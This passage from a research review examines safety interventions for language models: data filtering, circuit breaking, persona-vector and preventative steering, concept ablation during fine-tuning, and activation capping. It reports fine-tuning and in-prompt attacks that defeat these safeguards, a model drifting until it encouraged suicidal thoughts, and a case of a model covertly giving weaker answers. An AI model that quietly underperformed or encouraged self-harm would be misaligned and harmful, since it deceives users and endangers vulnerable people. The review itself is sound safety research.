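Filtering the pretraining data avoids this problem to the extent that the filter works, because the model has no earlier knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and used the biology part of WMDP to measure what they had learned. Their strongest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8 or 9% of the total. A less strict version, for the last stage of training, passed these documents to a small classifier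 that could readmit harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training and did not lower scores on standard tests of general abilities.

They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier attempts to make such safeguards resist tampering had typically failed within several hundred steps.

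The main rival in their tests was circuit breaking, which trains a LoRA to push the activations on harmful text at right angles to what they were before. Its aim is close to that of concept erasure, since it tries to scramble any linearly encoded information about the harmful text. The two approaches failed in different places:

| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the removed kind of text | resists for up to 10,000 steps | fails in less than a tenth of that |
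| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | unaffected | fails quickly |
| 16 example questions with answers in the prompt | partly resists | resists better |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | fails | resists |
| Fine-tuning, then a passage containing the answer | fails | fails |

A filtered model lacks the facts but can still use them when someone supplies them, for example through a web search. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model addressed this weakness and protected better against example questions, but no combination stopped the last attack.

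An attack of 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can run that many steps can usually run more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power, because building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Their models were also weak for their size and had no training as chat assistants.

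Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens out of the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep models from learning it while leaving biology intact. They either let the model read the medical tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced the tokens with a placeholder. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one thirtieth of the computation.

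The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. The figure of 7,000 doesn't measure how hard it would be to teach the model medicine afterwards. On that question, Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. They also used sparse autoencoders to label the medical tokens, which worked better than methods using ordinary labelled examples. An interpretability tool therefore helped make a lasting change in what a model can do, though not by changing the finished model's activations.

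Filtering is less suited to the traits that steering usually targets. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from pretraining data has sometimes made models less robust to attacks that elicit bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. If so, filtering is the most durable of the three operations for removing certain abilities, but it can't be relied on to change what a model is willing to do.

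Removing knowledge from a model also takes it away from people with good reasons to ask, such as doctors and security staff. Anthropic and AE Studio have tried a compromise called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It adds groups of extra neurons to every layer, with one group for each category of knowledge that has both good and harmful uses. Training on text from a category updates only that category's neurons, so a developer can later remove the group. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

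### Erasure as one layer among several

*A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (Sharma and Khattar, 2026) shows that fixed linear erasure isn't a lasting barrier once other people can edit a model's weights, though Sharma and Khattar accept that it may still be useful as one defence among several. Many developers keep the weights private and let users send only text. Hiding an ability might be enough in that setting, because users who can't reach the neurons can't restore them as Shone and Dunlap did.

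How much a safeguard adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the others. Suppose erasure stops 80% of harmful requests and an output classifier stops 90%. If they fail independently, 2% of requests get through, but if erasure misses every request the classifier misses, 10% get through and erasure has added nothing. Filtering and circuit breaking complement each other because they have different weaknesses. Developers would need similar evidence that concept erasure complements other safeguards, but researchers have tested it mostly on broad properties such as gender and part of speech.

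The recoveries by prompt matter even to a developer who keeps the weights private, because they required no access to the model's internals. Customers of a fine-tuning service can also change the model's behaviour through training without having the weights. Circuit breaking failed quickly after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, so the developer would need to retest a safeguard of this kind after each customer's training, however harmless the data.

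## Steering during training and in released models

A developer can also steer a model during fine-tuning and then discard the steering vector. The finished model runs without steering, but its weights differ from those the same data would have produced without the vector. Steering used this way is part of training, rather than a replacement for it or only a tool for understanding the model. Developers can also steer released models, either on every request or only on certain ones.

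### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the search for trait directions, which they call persona vectors. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the method and describes its steps. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite, and 50 questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt. A judge model scores the answers, and the researchers keep a pair of answers only if both are coherent and only the one given under the trait prompt shows the trait. They then average the activations over all tokens of each remaining answer and compute a mean-difference vector.

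A persona vector can help predict how a dataset will change a model. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that the distance fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model then showed. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed checking the data before training by comparing, for each prompt, the training answer with the model's own answer along the vector. If the training answers average 3 units along a sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 1, training is likely to make the model more sycophantic. This check could catch problems that a human reader would miss. Chen and colleagues found that training on wrong solutions to mathematics problems made a model more inclined to evil.

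In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) built a persona vector by the same procedure and added it to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which then gave broadly misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. But removing this vector from a copy trained on bad medical advice did not reduce that copy's misalignment. The rate was 27.3% with the vector removed, compared with 10.1% when they instead removed a direction estimated from the copy's own answers. A persona vector can therefore produce a behaviour without being the direction that a particular fine-tuned model relies on.

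### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors for preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose the training data fit best when activations extend 3 units along a sycophancy vector, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply those 3 units. If the developer adds 3 units throughout training, the weights have no need to supply them, and the model returns to 0 when the developer stops. The same simplified picture covers other interventions:

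| What the developer does during training | Model's position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Adds 3 units | 0 |
| Adds 5 units | −2 |
| Subtracts 3 units | 6 |
| Removes everything along the vector | 0 |

In the last case, the weights' contribution along the vector has no effect during training, so training does not push the weights to change in that direction.

Chen and Arditi compared preventative steering with steering after training in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 questions and answers. They suspected that learning unfamiliar facts would also teach the model to make things up, since both involve stating something it had no earlier grounds for. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Subtracting a hallucination vector afterwards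 brought hallucination back to its original level but cut accuracy to 37%. Adding the vector during training resulted in the same level of hallucination and 79% accuracy.

This study compares the methods at equal benefit, which most studies of side effects do not do. Steering after training also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, while preventative steering preserved them. The result comes from one small model and from the method's developers, and even with preventative steering, the model lost 14 points of accuracy on the facts that training was supposed to teach.

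They also tried preventative steering on medical data that didn't induce bad traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, as the simplified picture predicts when a developer adds more of a trait than the data would induce. MMLU scores barely changed, but a multiple-choice test wouldn't show whether the model had become reluctant to state things it knew.

A November 2026 audit found weaker effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to between 89 and 100%. The table shows how much of each trait remained with preventative steering at the highest strength they tried. It also shows how often harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench succeeded after training on the hallucination data:

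| Model | Sycophancy, steered | Hallucination, steered | Harmful requests, unsteered | Harmful requests, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues think that training on the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that the vector mostly prevented this. The sycophancy vector had mixed side effects. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark and fell on another. MMLU scores and coherence barely changed throughout, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these side effects.

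Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may explain why so much of each trait remained. Tang and colleagues also ran each setting only once. Their tests of steering after training used the original models, not the fine-tuned ones, so those tests don't show which method works better.

Riché and colleagues tested whether a model can learn one trait from a dataset without learning another, which is closer to what a developer needs. In one of their nine experiments, they used reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, to try to teach a model to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting were among the best existing methods. Inoculation prompting asks for the bad trait in the prompt during training and drops the request afterwards. The team's own method replaces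 the steering vector with a LoRA already trained to produce the bad trait. One version retained about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering did and suppressed more of the unwanted one, although the margins of error were wide.

A prompt, a vector and a LoRA can therefore all do the same job during training, which fits the view of steering as one more training method. The prompt has the most practical evidence. Riché and colleagues cite a result from MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in production reinforcement learning. The vector has an advantage when no prompt can bring out the trait, for instance because the model refuses. Preventative steering worked in two of three experiments of this kind, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods.

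### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted directions during training instead of adding them. The developer first fine-tunes the model normally and records how its activations have changed. The main directions of change, or sparse autoencoder features that capture it, become candidates for removal. A person or another language model reads the texts that activate each candidate most and picks out those that represent the unwanted concept. The developer then fine-tunes the original model again, replacing each activation h at several layers with

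h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. With a single column, this is the removal operation from the first section. The removal also applies when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights, so the model has to fit the data without those directions. After training, the developer stops removing them.

Drake and Eberstadt report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. CAFT did worse on average than preventative steering in experiments by Riché and colleagues. They took the directions from a LoRA trained on unrelated text so that every method had the same information, and their version may therefore have been weaker than the original.

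Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the directions without first training a misaligned model. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the same speaker as careful, and derived the directions from the differences in activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

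However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give. Its score for the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Riché and colleagues warn about results like this, because any method that stops a model from learning, such as setting the learning rate to zero, will also prevent misalignment. Nadaf also took both scores from the same ratings of how aligned the answers were, so the scores can't show whether the model lost only a bad character or failed to learn the task altogether.

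Nadaf's results depended on when the intervention happened and whether it acted on activations or weights. Removing the directions only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Blocking weight updates along the same directions, while leaving the activations alone, had no effect (26.6% compared with 26.7%). The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments trained different sets of weights. But the results suggest that intervening on activations during training can have an effect that the obvious equivalent in the weights can't, even though training still produces an ordinary set of weights.

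Subtracting a direction during training is riskier than removing it. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while subtracting a misalignment direction, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. In the 32B model it rose from 19% to 28%. Random directions of the same size did not raise the rate in either model. They attribute the increase to training pushing the weights further towards the trait to make up for the subtraction, as in the fourth row of the table above. A developer who had seen subtraction work in a finished model could easily make the mistake of using it during training.

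Milder constraints can also fail, because the model may still learn the unwanted trait. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes changes to features linked to misalignment in the training loss. Its best setting reduced misalignment by 95% and slightly lowered the share of incoherent answers. But Nadaf notes that the misalignment came back during a second pass through the training data. Nadaf also notes that Chen and colleagues had found a penalty on a trait direction ineffective because the model learned the trait along other directions. Nadaf's complete removal lasted through a second pass.

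Developers should also compare these methods with stopping training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that early stopping avoided emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code. It didn't work for models trained on bad medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and couldn't be separated from learning the task. A method like CAFT would be most useful in that case.

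These results are mixed for early supporters of steering. Preventative steering kept far more of what the model had learned than steering the finished model did, but it gives up the advantages of leaving the weights alone and being able to switch the vector off. It also depends less on knowing what the vector represents, because a developer can test whether the finished model behaves well even if the vector is mislabeled. CAFT depends more on interpretability, because someone has to decide which directions represent the unwanted concept before the second round of training.

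### Limiting activations along an "assistant" direction

Other methods act on the finished model. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction that separates a model's usual character, a helpful assistant, from the other characters it can play. The researchers had three open models answer questions as themselves and in up to 275 roles, such as a jester or a ghost. They then subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the normal assistant to get the direction v, which they call the Assistant Axis.

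Models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position τ along the axis and raise any activation that falls below it. They call this activation capping. With v scaled to length one, the new activation is

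h' = h + max(0, τ − v·h)v.

In the first section's example, v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), which extends 2 units along v. If τ is 3, the method adds 1 unit and gives (2.6, 1.8). If τ is 1, it changes nothing. The method is a special case of Herbster and colleagues' method of moving tokens to a target, in which the boundary and the target are the same point. It also has the form of one extra neuron that computes max(0, τ − v·h) and adds that multiple of v to h, so a developer could build it into the model's architecture.

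Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they measured, which was close to the assistant's average. They applied the cap to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The cap cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character, without lowering scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence.

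Those figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the layers and the value of τ. The jailbreaks had succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across their three models, so a 60% cut would still leave about 26 to 35% succeeding. None of the four ability tests covers fiction or role-play, where a user may want the model to leave its usual character. Requests for a particular literary voice were among the messages that caused drift.

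Activation capping is nonetheless a better candidate for an alignment intervention than most steering vectors. It does nothing while the model behaves normally, and it targets long conversations and hostile prompts. Under the strictest reading of "alignment intervention", a method must handle both. Lu and colleagues haven't shown that capping works better than further training aimed at the same failures.

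A developer who releases a model's weights, or lets customers fine-tune it, also needs to know whether steering will survive further training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested steering saved into the weights of five models. The changes to the weights persisted through ordinary fine-tuning, but in some runs the model returned to its old behaviour. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the weights whether the steering still works. The experiments didn't include models that learned the same behaviour through training alone, which might have lost it just as easily.

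### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic named steering vectors as a possible tool in a commercial product when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would give weaker answers, without telling the user, to requests about developing frontier AI, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic disclosed this policy in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. For risky questions about biology or cybersecurity, Fable 5 instead openly handed the user over to a less powerful model.

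The card, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, listed the means as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (the last of these includes LoRA). This wording confirms that Anthropic considered steering vectors usable in a released model, but it doesn't show how much they contributed or how well they worked.

AI researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The next day Anthropic apologised, told *Fortune* it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that it would openly switch such users to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which doesn't require a steering vector.

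On the most lenient reading, the hidden limits were an alignment intervention, since they were meant to make the model behave as its developer intended. But Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the policy plausibly contradicted the intentions Anthropic had published in Claude's Constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave. Under the Constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. If the model had learned that principle in training, the steering would have overridden it.

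The limits are more accurately described as a restriction on use than as an alignment measure. One test is whether the developer would switch the intervention off for a user it trusted. Anthropic uses its own models for AI research, as one critic quoted by Goldman complained, so it objected only to certain people having the ability. But a developer would not want a model to invent facts or encourage suicide for any user, however trusted. Activation capping mostly counts as an alignment measure by this test, though a developer might reasonably relax it for a novelist.

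The episode is weak evidence that steering can improve a model's behaviour. Making answers worse is much easier than making them honest, and steering's tendency to reduce a model's ability, often a drawback, doesn't matter when reduced ability is the aim. The system card also listed steering alongside prompting and fine-tuning as means to the same end, which fits the view that it is one of several ways to adapt a model.

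Steering can act on single requests without changing the stored weights, so auditors who inspected only the weights would miss it, as would auditors who tested the public model without triggering the classifier. Forethought argues that companies should take guarantees about how they run a model as seriously as their published rules for its behaviour. To check such a guarantee, auditors would need to know every vector, hidden prompt and adapter that the developer may apply to live requests, and what triggers each one.
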